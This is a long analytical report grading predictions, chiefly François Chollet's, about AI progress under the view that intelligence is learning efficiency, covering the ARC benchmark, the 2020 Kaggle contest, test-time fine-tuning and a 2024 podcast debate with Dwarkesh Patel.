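# Predictions about AI progress by researchers who define intelligence as learning efficiency, 2019 to 2026: the track record

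## The efficiency view of intelligence and how its predictions are graded

The efficiency view defines intelligence as learning new skills from little practice and little built-in knowledge, so skill at many tasks is not enough to show intelligence. The best-known statement of this view is *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019. The paper came with a test, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

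Researchers soon applied the efficiency view to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. These models learn by predicting text, and they train on more of it than a person could read in thousands of years. Someone who holds the efficiency view can accept that such a model knows a great deal and still expect it to fail on a problem unlike anything in its training. Chollet and several other researchers predicted that language models would stall on novel problems and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person, was a long way off. ARC measures performance on novel problems, so readers can check many of these predictions, which is unusual for arguments about AGI.

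### What the definition claims

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for priors, experience and generalization difficulty.

The scope is the range of tasks used to compare systems. Chollet thinks no system, human or machine, learns everything well. Humans, for example, are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. So when he calls intelligence "general", he means general across the things humans do.

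Priors are the information a system has about a task before it starts, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how much the test differs from practice. It is zero when the simplest program that works during practice also works on the test, and it grows as the test requires more that practice never required.

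In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and Chollet averages this over the ways training might go and over the tasks in the scope, with a weight for how much we value each task. He defines the terms by the length of computer programs. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest program that produces a good solution S, and H(S | X) for the length when the program gets X for free. Priors are then (H(S) − H(S | starting system)) ÷ H(S), the share of the solution that the system already contained. Generalization difficulty is H(S | best practice-time program, starting system) ÷ H(S), the share still missing. Experience adds up, step by step, how much each new piece of data could have shortened the missing part, again divided by H(S).

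This formula helps distinguish fair comparisons from unfair ones. Nobody uses it to calculate an intelligence score, because no algorithm can compute H in general.

Suppose two systems both reach 80 per cent on a new task, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. A leaderboard would rank them equally, but the formula gives them different scores, as some invented numbers show. Both systems start with priors of 0.1. The ten examples give the quick learner experience worth 0.4 and leave half the solution to work out, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. The ten million examples cover the task so densely that only 0.05 of the solution is missing. The slow learner also needed the same information many times, and the formula counts it each time, so say its experience comes to 7.9. It scores 0.8 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 + 7.9) = 0.005. The quick learner's score is 160 times the slow learner's,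 far less than a million times, because the formula measures relevant new information rather than the number of examples.

Chollet says the slow learner's makers "buy" its skill. He gives the example of a lookup table that answers each new situation with the stored response to the most similar old one. Given unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game, but it would understand nothing outside that game. He saw the same pattern in OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. Built-in knowledge can also produce skill without any learning, as in a chess program that plays well because its makers coded their understanding of the game into it.

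He argues that people miss this because inferring general ability from skill works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and anyone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill in a different way.

The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a high score can come from sheer quantity of data. This is close to a point of logic, and the lookup table proves it. The second is that the deep learning systems of 2019 were in effect large lookup tables, able to cope only with small departures from their training data. This claim is less certain, because it was an interpretation of the evidence at the time. The predictions about language models depended on it, but nothing in the definition prevents a system trained on enormous amounts of data from also learning to generalize.

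### One ARC puzzle, step by step

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new input. ARC Prize's page *ARC-AGI-1* illustrates the benchmark with task 3aa6fb7a (ARC Prize is the competition, later a foundation, that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024). The grids below follow the transcription in geometor's *004 • History*, a log of attempts to solve the task by machine. Digits stand for colours and dots for the empty background.

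```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
input     output       input     output       input
.......   .......      ....88.   ....88.      .....88
.8.....   .81....      .....8.   ....18.      88....8
.88....   .88....      ..8....   ..81...      8......
....88.   ....88.      ..88...   ..88...      ...8...
.....8.   ....18.      .......   .......      ...88..
.......   .......      ....8..   ...18..      .8.....
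.......   .......      ...88..   ...88..      88.....
```

A person looks at the first pair and sees two L-shaped things, each made of three touching cells. In the output both are still there, and each has gained one cell of colour 1. Where? In the notch, so that the L becomes a full two-by-two square. The second pair has three Ls and the same thing happens to each, which makes the guess fairly safe. The test input has four Ls. Filling each notch gives the answer:

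```
.....88
88...18
81.....
...81..
...88..
18.....
88.....
```

Even this easy task involves some generalization difficulty. The L at the left edge, in the second and third rows, has its notch at the lower right, unlike any of the five Ls in the demonstrations. A solver that had memorized which small patterns turn into which would have no entry for this L, but one with the idea of "the missing corner of a square" could treat it like the others.

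Solving the puzzle requires no language or facts about the world, but it does require assuming that touching cells of one colour form an object, that the object stays in place from input to output, and that squares have corners. Chollet took these assumptions from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that humans start life with basic notions of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He tried to make ARC require only those notions.

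The 2019 corpus had 1,000 different tasks, with 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. Tasks had an average of 3.3 demonstrations, and grids could be up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Solvers had three tries (later competitions allow two) and had to get the grid's size and every cell right. In mid-2024 ARC Prize added a semi-private set of 100 unpublished tasks for testing commercial models. The second benchmark kept the format.

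### Efficient on the task, or efficient over a lifetime

Saying that a system "learns from three examples" can refer to two kinds of efficiency. Test-time efficiency measures only how many examples, or how many moves in a game, the system needs before it can do a new task. Lifetime efficiency also counts everything the system learned from earlier, which for a language model includes all of its training text. A model that has read much of the internet and then solves the puzzle above from two demonstrations has high test-time efficiency but far lower lifetime efficiency than a child.

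The 2019 formula counts the demonstrations as experience and whatever the model absorbed beforehand as priors, though only so far as it helps with the task. For the same performance, training on ten thousand ARC-like puzzles therefore lowers a model's intelligence under the formula much more than training on novels and tax law, which lowers it only a little. An ARC score, however, records only right and wrong answers. Every solver gets the same few demonstrations, and nobody measures its priors. Chollet's guidelines for an ideal test advise against using it on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Read strictly, that rules out any large language model, yet ARC Prize tests them routinely. The fairness of the comparison therefore depends heavily on the novelty of the hidden tasks.

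People's prior experience also complicates the comparison. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, points out that people solve these puzzles partly by analogy with common sense they gained from watching the physical world. An adult who needs only two demonstrations is also drawing on what they have learned since childhood.

Later disputes often depend on which kind of efficiency the speaker means. After an OpenAI model that had trained on some of ARC's public tasks scored well, a post on the forum LessWrong, *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated*, argued that a version of the test that allows such training is no longer the AGI test. Its author soon withdrew the word "cheated". The opposing view in the discussion was that such training mostly teaches a model the answer format. The training broke no rules, since the 2019 paper assumes that every solver has access to the training tasks.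 The complaint has some force if it is about lifetime efficiency, but an ARC score can't show whether it is right.

Chollet saw early that right-or-wrong scoring was crude. He suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and scoring it by how much feedback it needed, which he called a more direct measure of intelligence as he defined it. The third ARC benchmark goes in that direction by counting a player's moves in unfamiliar games. It too measures efficiency at test time.

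Neither count includes computation. The 2019 paper lists efficiency in computing power, time, energy and risk as possible additions but leaves them out of the formula. Under a strict reading of the definition, a system that tries a million candidate answers to one small puzzle does not score lower for the computation it uses.

### Whose predictions count

This report includes a prediction if the reason behind it is that AI systems learn inefficiently: that they need too much data, or can't pick up a new task from a few examples. This excludes most critics of language models. Those who doubt the models because they invent facts, have no bodies or lose money may be right or wrong, but their reasons don't bear on the efficiency view. Chollet and Knoop clearly qualify. Others qualify for only some of their predictions.

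In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), Melanie Mitchell calls herself a big fan of ARC but doubts that solving it would be enough to achieve AGI. She objects to one high-scoring method because it generated thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, whereas "the better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do." This is an efficiency argument, but it concerns the amount of search, which Chollet's formula leaves out. She counts as a proponent where she argues this way and as an independent critic elsewhere.

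### The grading rules

Proponents of the efficiency view have made four sorts of statement, and a single pass mark would not suit them all.

A dated forecast names an outcome and a time. Robert Lange's summary *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* includes a small one from 13 February 2020, just after the first ARC competition opened. Chollet tweeted that someone smart and motivated could, in a few weeks, develop an approach that solved about 5 to 10 per cent of the hidden tasks. The winner of the three-month competition solved about 21 per cent, so the forecast held, though the winner may have taken more than a few weeks.

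A stated condition is a researcher's account of what would change their mind. In 2019 Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might turn out to be capable of stronger generalization. He added that beating people at a game after unlimited training would not show this, and that he wanted evidence that accounted for priors and data. Grading this condition means checking whether it was met and, if so, whether he changed his mind.

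Claims about mechanism describe how a system works inside. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* quotes Chollet saying that models like ChatGPT fail at ARC "because they're basically frozen at inference time" (while answering) and so learn nothing. Companies do usually keep a model's internal weights fixed while it answers, but whether a model has "learned" when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt depends on what the word means. Claims about mechanism are graded only on the results they imply.

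Definitions get no grade. The verdicts for everything else are these:

- *Held*: the time ran out, or the test took place, and the result agreed with the prediction.
- *Failed*: a result contradicted it within its own terms. A claim that some kind of system can never do a thing fails the first time one does it, however long that takes.
- *Held and later overtaken*: a claim about the systems of its day, or one without an end date, fitted the results for a while and then stopped fitting. The dates go with the verdict, since three months and five years are different achievements.
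- *Not testable*: no available result could decide it. This includes forecasts whose date still lies ahead in October 2026.

This report reads the words of each prediction in the sense the speaker gave them at the time. If a forecast about language models made an exception for models combined with program search, a success by such a combination doesn't refute it, but exceptions the speaker added later don't count. When a prediction has two fair readings, the report grades the plainer one and notes the other. Caveats count as part of the prediction, so Chollet gets credit for warning in 2019 that his hopes for what an ARC solver could do "may well prove fully incorrect". The report uses a score to grade only predictions about the same set of tasks, because public and unpublished tasks differ in difficulty and in how likely a model is to have seen them.

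This report grades each predicted date for AGI against the forecaster's own definition of AGI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, and rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that automates most economically valuable work. AI could meet the economic definition years before it meets the efficiency one.

This report does not grade definitions, because a definition fixes how someone will use a word, and no score can contradict that. If a model gets every ARC task right, "intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency" is as true as before. One can still argue that the word is a bad fit. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion reduces to learning efficiency, but concedes that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would probably not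 object, since he says that his definition is not the "one true" definition and that he wants it to be useful. It could still turn out not to be useful. If inefficient learners went on to do everything people had wanted from intelligent machines, the definition would not be false, but fewer people would care about it.

A forecast assumes more than the definition does. "Language models will not solve ARC" depends on the definition, a claim about mechanism (the models mostly retrieve what they have stored), and the assumption that ARC tasks require efficient learning. When a language model solves ARC, at least one of these was wrong, but the score does not identify which. The forecast may have misdescribed the mechanism, or the new model may work differently from the old ones. The test may also have been flawed, which Chollet thought possible from the start. He wrote in 2019 that ARC did not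 quantify generalization, that nobody had shown its scores to predict anything outside the test, and that 1,000 tasks might be few enough to allow shortcuts. Any of these explanations may be right, but the forecast still failed. A proponent who blames the test every time can keep the definition, but the failed forecasts still count against the track record.

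## 2019 to 2023: the first claims and a benchmark language models could not do

### What Chollet expected of ARC

In November 2019 Chollet wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no existing machine learning technique appeared able to approach ARC. He included deep learning, the method behind language models, which fits a large network of simple units to many examples. He expected it to fail because an ARC task offers only a handful of examples and no test task appears in the training set. In his summary at the end of the paper, he wrote without hedging that ARC "cannot be meaningfully approached by current machine learning techniques".

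Both versions concern the techniques of 2019, but some readers read a broader claim into them. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, a contestant's account of the first ARC competition, gives the message as "deep learning cannot solve the ARC benchmark". A single success by any deep learning system, present or future, would refute that. Chollet had allowed that descendants of deep learning might do better, so he should be graded on the narrower claim he wrote.

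Chollet based the claim on a scale that ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task, such as spotting a cat in an unfamiliar photograph. Broad generalization means handling unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks, as a robot would have to do to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and the only examples he knew of were living things. He placed the deep learning of 2019 at the local level and designed ARC to measure broad generalization.

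Chollet makes a more ambitious claim in the abstract, where he argues that ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems one has not been prepared for. People later disputed this phrase, and it fits badly with the rest of the paper. Chollet reserved the term "general intelligence" for extreme generalization but listed ARC as a test of broad generalization only, so by his own scale a system could pass ARC and still lack general intelligence.

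He nevertheless expected that if a machine could do ARC as well as people, you could program it just by showing it a few demonstrations, and it would take on a wide range of work that normally needs human fluid intelligence. He reasoned that human scores on similar puzzles predict success across other mental tasks, and that a machine built on the same basic notions as people should be good at roughly the same things.

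The first reason seems to conflict with Chollet's own warning against inferring general ability from a machine's skill at chess just because that inference works for people. He could reply that nobody can practise for ARC's hidden tasks, unlike chess, so a machine that solves them probably does so in roughly the way people do. That reply works only if ARC has no shortcuts, and he wasn't sure of this. He compared his hopes to those of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who in 1973 expected progress in chess to bring progress on broad abilities. At the end of 2023 no machine had reached human level on ARC, so this prediction was *not testable*.

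### What a solver would need, and what might go wrong

Chollet also advised researchers to treat ARC as a problem in program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces given examples. Researchers would first design a small programming language whose basic commands express the notions people start life with, such as objects, symmetry and counting. For each puzzle, the solver would use this language to write candidate programs that turn the demonstration inputs into the outputs, reusing pieces that worked on earlier puzzles. It would then rank the candidates by simplicity or by a learned estimate of their likelihood, and run the best three on the test input. Chollet didn't expect the simplest candidate to be reliably right, because a rule can fit every demonstration and still fail on the test.

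He thought that designing the language was itself critical to progress towards general AI, but he gave no date for this research bet. The closest he came to a deadline for any of his claims was saying that he expected results to confirm or refute them "in the near future", once people had made enough progress on ARC.

Chollet admitted that ARC did not quantify generalization and might contain shortcuts. He also doubted whether it captured the notions humans are born with, since psychologists had not settled what those notions are. He wrote that a typical person could solve most of the tasks, but he had checked only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one. That shows the tasks can be solved, but it is weak evidence about people's average score.

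Chollet proposed public competitions on the unpublished tasks as a safeguard against shortcuts. He reasoned that many competitors would quickly find any unintelligent trick that could beat ARC.

### The 2020 contest on Kaggle

The first of these competitions ran on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, and closed on 28 May 2020. Entrants submitted code, which Kaggle ran under a time limit on 100 tasks the entrants never saw. Scoring followed the paper's rules.

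*Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* reports that the winner solved 21 tasks. *Learning to Solve Abstract Reasoning Problems with Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2024) gives the winner's error rate as 0.794, or slightly under 21 per cent correct. Some ARC tasks have more than one test grid, so the two figures agree if Kaggle counted grids and the 100 tasks had 102 grids in total.

The winning program used brute-force search. Its author had written 142 elementary grid operations by hand, and the program tried chains of them, looking for one that turned every demonstration input into its output. A short chain could solve the earlier puzzle with the L-shaped pieces without referring to squares or notches. It would cut the grid into its connected shapes, paint the empty cells in each shape's enclosing rectangle with colour 1, and put the pieces back.

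The number of possible chains limits this approach. With 142 operations there are about 20,000 chains of two, 2.9 million of three and over 400 million of four. A faster computer allows perhaps one more step. Adding operations helps with some puzzles but lengthens the search for all the others. The contestant writing for Weights & Biases also noticed that people often invent an operation for one puzzle and never need it again. A language that included all of these operations would be almost as large as an ordinary programming language.

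That contestant's own program shows how badly hand-written operations could transfer. It solved 20 training tasks, 8 test tasks and only 1 evaluation task.

Entries based on deep learning did far worse than the winner. None scored above 1 per cent, which is what Chollet had predicted.

The contest is weaker evidence on whether Chollet was right to recommend program synthesis. Weights & Biases' contestant recalls that everyone was building a special-purpose language because Chollet had suggested it, and that the limit on computing time rewarded fast search. We don't know what the same effort would have achieved with another method. The winner's success also owed much to the 142 operations, which by Chollet's reasoning reflect the intelligence of the person who wrote them. The winner seems to have agreed, and said afterwards that he didn't feel his solution brought anyone closer to AGI.

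According to the same account, the organizers were confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 tasks. If so, their forecast failed by a task or so. This is a recollection with no name or exact wording attached, so it deserves less weight than Chollet's tweet of February 2020.

Even the 21 per cent is probably too high, because during the contest entrants saw their scores on the same 100 tasks that decided the result. An entrant who added an operation, checked the score and removed the operation if the score did not improve was gradually fitting the program to the hidden tasks without seeing them. ARC Prize lists the same private set as the basis for the final rankings of 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, so later contests reused tasks that earlier scores had already revealed some information about.

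Chollet's plan for exposing shortcuts partly worked. Within three months, competitors found a method that solved a fifth of the tasks, though he would probably not call it intelligent. The method then stopped improving, and by early 2024 the best score by any method was still only 33 per cent.

### Why bigger language models hardly moved the score

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 0 per cent on ARC, and the company's GPT-4o scored 5 per cent four years later. Both are base language models, which answer directly, without a long trained reasoning process first. Chollet cited both figures in a December 2024 statement that Willison (2024) reproduces on his blog.

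The gap between the two scores is only approximate because GPT-3's zero comes from the public evaluation tasks, whereas ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. Both scores are still far below what hand-written search had achieved in 2020.

Chollet argued that these models fail because they stop learning before the test begins. Training stores patterns from a vast amount of text in a network, and a bigger network trained on more text stores more patterns. But each ARC puzzle requires its own combination of familiar ideas, one that nobody has written down. On this account, a larger model does better on a question to the extent that its training text contains similar ones. Scale should therefore help more with exam questions, which have thousands of close matches on the internet, than with hidden ARC tasks, which should have few or none.

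More mundane factors probably also explain some of the gap. GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while three demonstrations with the largest grids contain 5,400 cells. Models of this type also process a grid as a line of text, so two cells that touch vertically may be dozens of symbols apart.

Scoring whole grids as right or wrong also hides partial progress. The median ARC grid is 9 cells by 10. A model that gets each of the 90 cells right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole grid right with probability 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent. At 99 per cent per cell, the figure is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real errors aren't independent, but a model could still improve considerably before its score rose, so a flat score doesn't prove that models weren't improving. However, difficult grids can't fully explain the low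 scores, because GPT-4 also fell well short of people in 2023 on ConceptARC, a set of deliberately easier puzzles.

A better test of Chollet's explanation is to let a network keep learning on the hidden task. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means changing a system's behaviour or weights for the task it is given. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a deep learning system that does this and helped win the 2023 ARCathon, a successor to the Kaggle contest.

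The system adds two steps to a network already trained on ARC tasks. In one, it alters the puzzle in several ways, has the network answer each version, undoes the alterations and takes a vote among the answers. This multiplied accuracy on the private tasks by 2.6. In the other, it fine-tunes the network, that is, trains it a little further, during the test. This multiplied accuracy by another 3, making the system almost eight times as accurate as the network without either step.

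Altering puzzles also gets round Chollet's attempt to choose ARC tasks for which nobody could easily manufacture new data. With the background kept black and the same change applied to every grid in a task, there are 362,880 ways to rearrange the other nine colours and eight ways to orient the grids by rotation or reflection, which gives about 2.9 million versions of one puzzle. These versions all have essentially the same rule, so Chollet was right that new rules are hard to manufacture. But a network can still learn from them that the choice of colours usually doesn't matter, which people already know when they first see a puzzle.

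The ARCathon result counts both for and against him. His claim about mechanism implied that networks that stay fixed during the test would do badly and that learning during the test would help. On the evidence up to the end of 2023, that *held*. His claim that deep learning could not meaningfully approach ARC *held and was later overtaken*. It fitted the 2020 contest but not the 2023 one, which deep learning helped win about four years after he made the claim. A first-place system built around a neural network is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of his words, although fine-tuning on each hidden task was arguably a new technique, in which case his statement about the techniques of 2019 was never wrong. The stronger claim that contestants remembered, that deep learning cannot *solve* ARC, had not failed by then, because nothing had solved it.

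### What the same models gained elsewhere

While their ARC scores stayed near zero, language models improved greatly on other tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, when guessing would get 25. OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3 scored zero, as it had on ARC, but GPT-4 solved 67 per cent.

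Anyone who used ARC to predict how useful language models would become would have been badly wrong. Chollet's caveat that the test's predictive value was unproven allows for this error, but it doesn't show whether he expected the gains in usefulness.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that deep learning could reach any level of skill at any task if its training examples densely covered the possible situations. By 2023, language models had become good at exams and short programs, and he could fairly cite this claim to explain why, since both are among the things the internet covers most thoroughly.

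But Chollet also said that such coverage was impractical for valuable uses in the real world. His example was a car that can drive itself anywhere, and he cited evidence that 30 million training situations had not been enough to teach a network to drive by plain imitation. By the end of 2023, programmers were using language models at work every day, so part of his argument must be wrong. Either the internet covered programming densely enough to make this possible, in which case dense coverage was practical for at least one valuable use, or the models were generalizing further than a lookup table could.

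His best defence is that these models were still unreliable in 2023 and that driving demands far more reliability than drafting code for a person to check. His driving example stands, since no car could yet drive itself everywhere. But his general claim about valuable uses *held and was later overtaken*, sometime between the first coding assistants of 2021 and the wide use of GPT-4 in 2023.

Chollet also listed AI assistants in the paper among the flexible systems that the field was starting to build, which he described as hybrids of machine learning and hand-written symbolic rules. Hundreds of millions of people soon tried ChatGPT, whose answers come from a very large network trained on text. He was right that flexible assistants were coming but seems to have expected them to be built differently. He mentioned assistants only as an example in brackets, so grading the remark as a forecast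 would be harsh.

Two of Chollet's statements from 2021 show that he expected deep learning to matter a great deal. In a talk during the week that Keras, his neural network library, turned six, he said that deep learning had realized only a small fraction of its potential. He thought it would spread to every problem where it could help and become as common as web development, in a transformation lasting several decades. This forecast was about how widely people would use deep learning, and it did not predict that one text-predicting model would go from failing every programming problem in a test to solving two-thirds of them in under three years. It was *not testable* at the end of 2023 because it had decades left to run, though no evidence had contradicted it.

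Chollet's other prediction, also from 2021, was that nearly every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. He made it in a Twitter thread. According to The Free Press Journal, he named physics, chemistry, biology and even archaeology, and compared them to ordinary businesses. The idea that most companies would become technology companies would have sounded far-fetched in 2000, he argued, yet Walmart and FedEx now depend on software while still selling groceries and delivering parcels.

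The comparison suggests that the forecast was fairly modest. Archaeologists would still study the past, but mostly with computational methods. A science could change that much without any machine being intelligent in Chollet's sense, so the forecast is consistent with his low opinion of what language models could do with novel problems. It also fits his 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines keep improving themselves.

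Chollet returned to the thread in September 2026, saying that people had pushed back hard on the idea in 2021 and that it was now "looking obvious by the day". Elon Musk replied that the timeline was conservative and that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. The Free Press Journal points out that Musk's claim is much stronger, because AI can become indispensable to a science without outperforming the best people in it.

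Chollet's forecast was *not testable* at the end of 2023 and still isn't in 2026, because the period he gave runs from 2031 to 2041. It may be impossible to settle even then, because he gave no measure of when a science has become a branch of computer science. Job titles may not show the change, since biologists who spend their days running simulations may still call themselves biologists.

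## 2024 before o3: the explicit predictions and the first attempts to break them

Chollet's 2019 claims were about machine learning in general. In June 2024 he said what he expected of large language models, and gave a number and a deadline. In the podcast episode *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Dwarkesh Patel spent an hour and a half arguing the case for language models with the two founders of ARC Prize. Chollet's answers are his fullest statement on the subject from before the first reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer.

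### The terms of the prize

Chollet and Knoop opened the contest on 11 June, the day the interview came out. ARC Prize (2024) said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that scaling up language models would not enable them to learn new skills. It sought methods that learn during the test. The best score on the private tasks was 34 per cent.

A team could win $500,000 by scoring 85 per cent, which Chollet gave as the average for ordinary people. Patel objected that these people were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, and might not be typical. Each entry had 12 hours to solve 100 puzzles, with no internet access and a single graphics chip. Patel thought the chip had a tenth of the power of a current one. These limits ruled out GPT-4o and its rivals, which run on their owners' computers. On 27 June ARC Prize opened a second leaderboard for these models, with no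 prizes.

Knoop did not expect anyone to win the contest in 2024, and he guessed that ARC would take years to solve. He was right about 2024, since nobody in the contest reached 85 per cent. His other guess seemed likely to be right until December.

### The forecast and its caveats

Patel first asked why the biggest language model of the coming year wouldn't master ARC. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80% in a year," but he didn't rule it out. He said ARC might have flaws and that someone might beat it by training a model on millions of similar puzzles until some overlapped with the hidden ones. He would call that memorization, so he would want to see how a model had reached 80 per cent before deciding what the score meant.

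Later Patel asked whether a model that scored 80 per cent within a year would put us on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, though he would want its training to include no attempt to anticipate the hidden puzzles.

The forecast ran to June 2025. Its caveat is about what a high score would show, so it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate if a model reached one. But "pretty skeptical" is a mild phrase that someone who put the chance at one in five could fairly use.

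Chollet also had good reason to ask about the method. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* concedes that anyone with a data centre could solve ARC, without spending very much, by trying every short program in a suitable small programming language.

### Fetching programs and building them

Chollet's doubts came from his view of how language models work. He thought that training fills a model with a vast number of small, reusable programs, and that the model answers a question by finding a stored program that fits and running it on the new values. He was willing to call this reasoning in a weak sense. But he thought language models were very poor at reasoning in the stronger sense, which means putting together a new program from old pieces when no stored one fits.

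His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, because examples on the internet often use those numbers. But they failed at nine, he said, although nine is no harder than three for anyone who understands the procedure.

If this picture is right, a bigger model has more programs but is no better at building new ones. Chollet said that GPT-4 had more skill than its predecessors but "the same degree of generalization," so scaling had not made it more intelligent. When Patel pressed him, he agreed that language models generalize somewhat, because a network with limited space has to store its procedures in reusable pieces. But he thought this could never take them beyond local generalization, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar task.

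He saw adaptation at test time as what frozen models were missing. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly novel relative to its training data. The same evidence would impress him from any other technique. This condition is reasonable but hard to grade, because he didn't say how many cases make a critical mass, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has trained on. ARC's hidden tasks were the closest thing to an agreed source of novel tasks.

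He expected the missing part to be "very hard and unobvious." He planned to build a hybrid that reasons by program search and uses neural networks to suggest where to search next.

### Programmers and the charge against OpenAI

Chollet applied the same reasoning to work. He thought that if a company hired a language model as a programmer, the boss would probably notice on the first day. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years than there were in 2024. That forecast runs to June 2029, so it is *not testable* yet.

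A few minutes after these remarks, he conceded that memorization can automate almost any work that doesn't change, potentially including many jobs. The remarks fit badly with that concession, because if it is true, a system could fail every test of intelligence he cared about and still transform the economy.

He also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years," because it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and because excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas. The claim is *not testable*, since nobody can observe a world without OpenAI. Chollet's own account of AGI also counts against it. He said that intelligence would be of little use without an extensive memory to work from, and by his description the language-model boom was building that memory.

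More than two years later, on 3 October 2026, TechRadar ran the remark in a headline with no date and without the word "probably" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). The line under the headline is about AI models becoming more and more advanced, so a reader could easily take the remark for Chollet's opinion of the models of 2026, although he made it before the first reasoning model came out.

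### Patel's replies

Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, but he made a strong case. He asked why a task has to be new to the model at all. He argued that if a model trained on nearly everything people do, its training data would include most of the tasks it was given at work, even many that would be new to any one person. Companies could record the screens of all their remote workers and train a model on the recordings. If that model did those workers' jobs, it would hardly matter whether we called its ability memorization.

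Chollet answered that the world keeps changing and that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so even millions of training tasks cover none of it. He argued that if our ancestors' surroundings had been predictable, evolution would have given us fixed behaviour, as it did many insects. This is a good argument that some adaptation is necessary, but it doesn't show how much. A company can retrain a model every few months, and many jobs change more slowly than that.

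Patel also suspected a double standard, in which people say that a child who practises algebra for years has "learned" it but that a model with the same skill has "memorized" it. Chollet accepted part of this. He said that most of what people learn in school is memorization, and that humans always mix the two. But he claimed that humans can also do something else when memorization isn't enough.

Patel's best evidence was a translation experiment. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Patel doubted that he could learn Spanish that way. Chollet assumed that the model was using a suitable template from its training data, and said that if it could learn new things so well, it would also do well on ARC. Unless someone can search the training data, the template explanation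 can be applied to any success. Chollet's claim about ARC is better because ARC scores could prove it wrong.

Finally, Patel said his more optimistic friends agreed that scale was not enough. They wanted to add reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good results, so that a model would favour lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They thought this was fairly straightforward and would happen within a couple of years. Chollet thought it was the hard part, but he agreed that the question was empirical.

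*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary by a self-declared sceptic of short AGI timelines, agrees with Chollet on most of these points. It acknowledges that when models do well on exams and badly on ARC, sceptics stop assuming that exams measure progress towards AGI and keep believing that current methods won't get there. This is legitimate, but sceptics who do this need to say which test they would accept, as Chollet had done.

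### Training on the puzzle itself

Before the interview, Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, had already shared first place in the 2023 ARCathon, a competition on ARC, with a score of 30 per cent, according to ARC Prize. Patel said that Cole's score had reached 35 per cent by June 2024. The model had only 240 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while Patel estimated that the leading commercial models were a thousand times bigger.

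Cole's method was still test-time fine-tuning, the extra training on each hidden puzzle that had helped win that contest. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, a program can hide each output grid in turn, train the network to produce it from the other two pairs, and repeat this with altered copies of the puzzle. The network then attempts the real test input.

Chollet said the method was working extremely well, and that such a model scored a negligible 1 or 2 per cent without it. The team measured an almost eightfold gain from fine-tuning and voting together, which suggests that a system scoring 35 per cent with both would score slightly more than Chollet's figure without them, about 4 or 5 per cent.

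Others found similar gains. A team at MIT led by Ekin Akyürek got a sixfold gain from training on each test puzzle, compared with a network given only ordinary fine-tuning, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the next year's contest, which used the harder second benchmark, built on a 2024 entry that also trained on each test puzzle.

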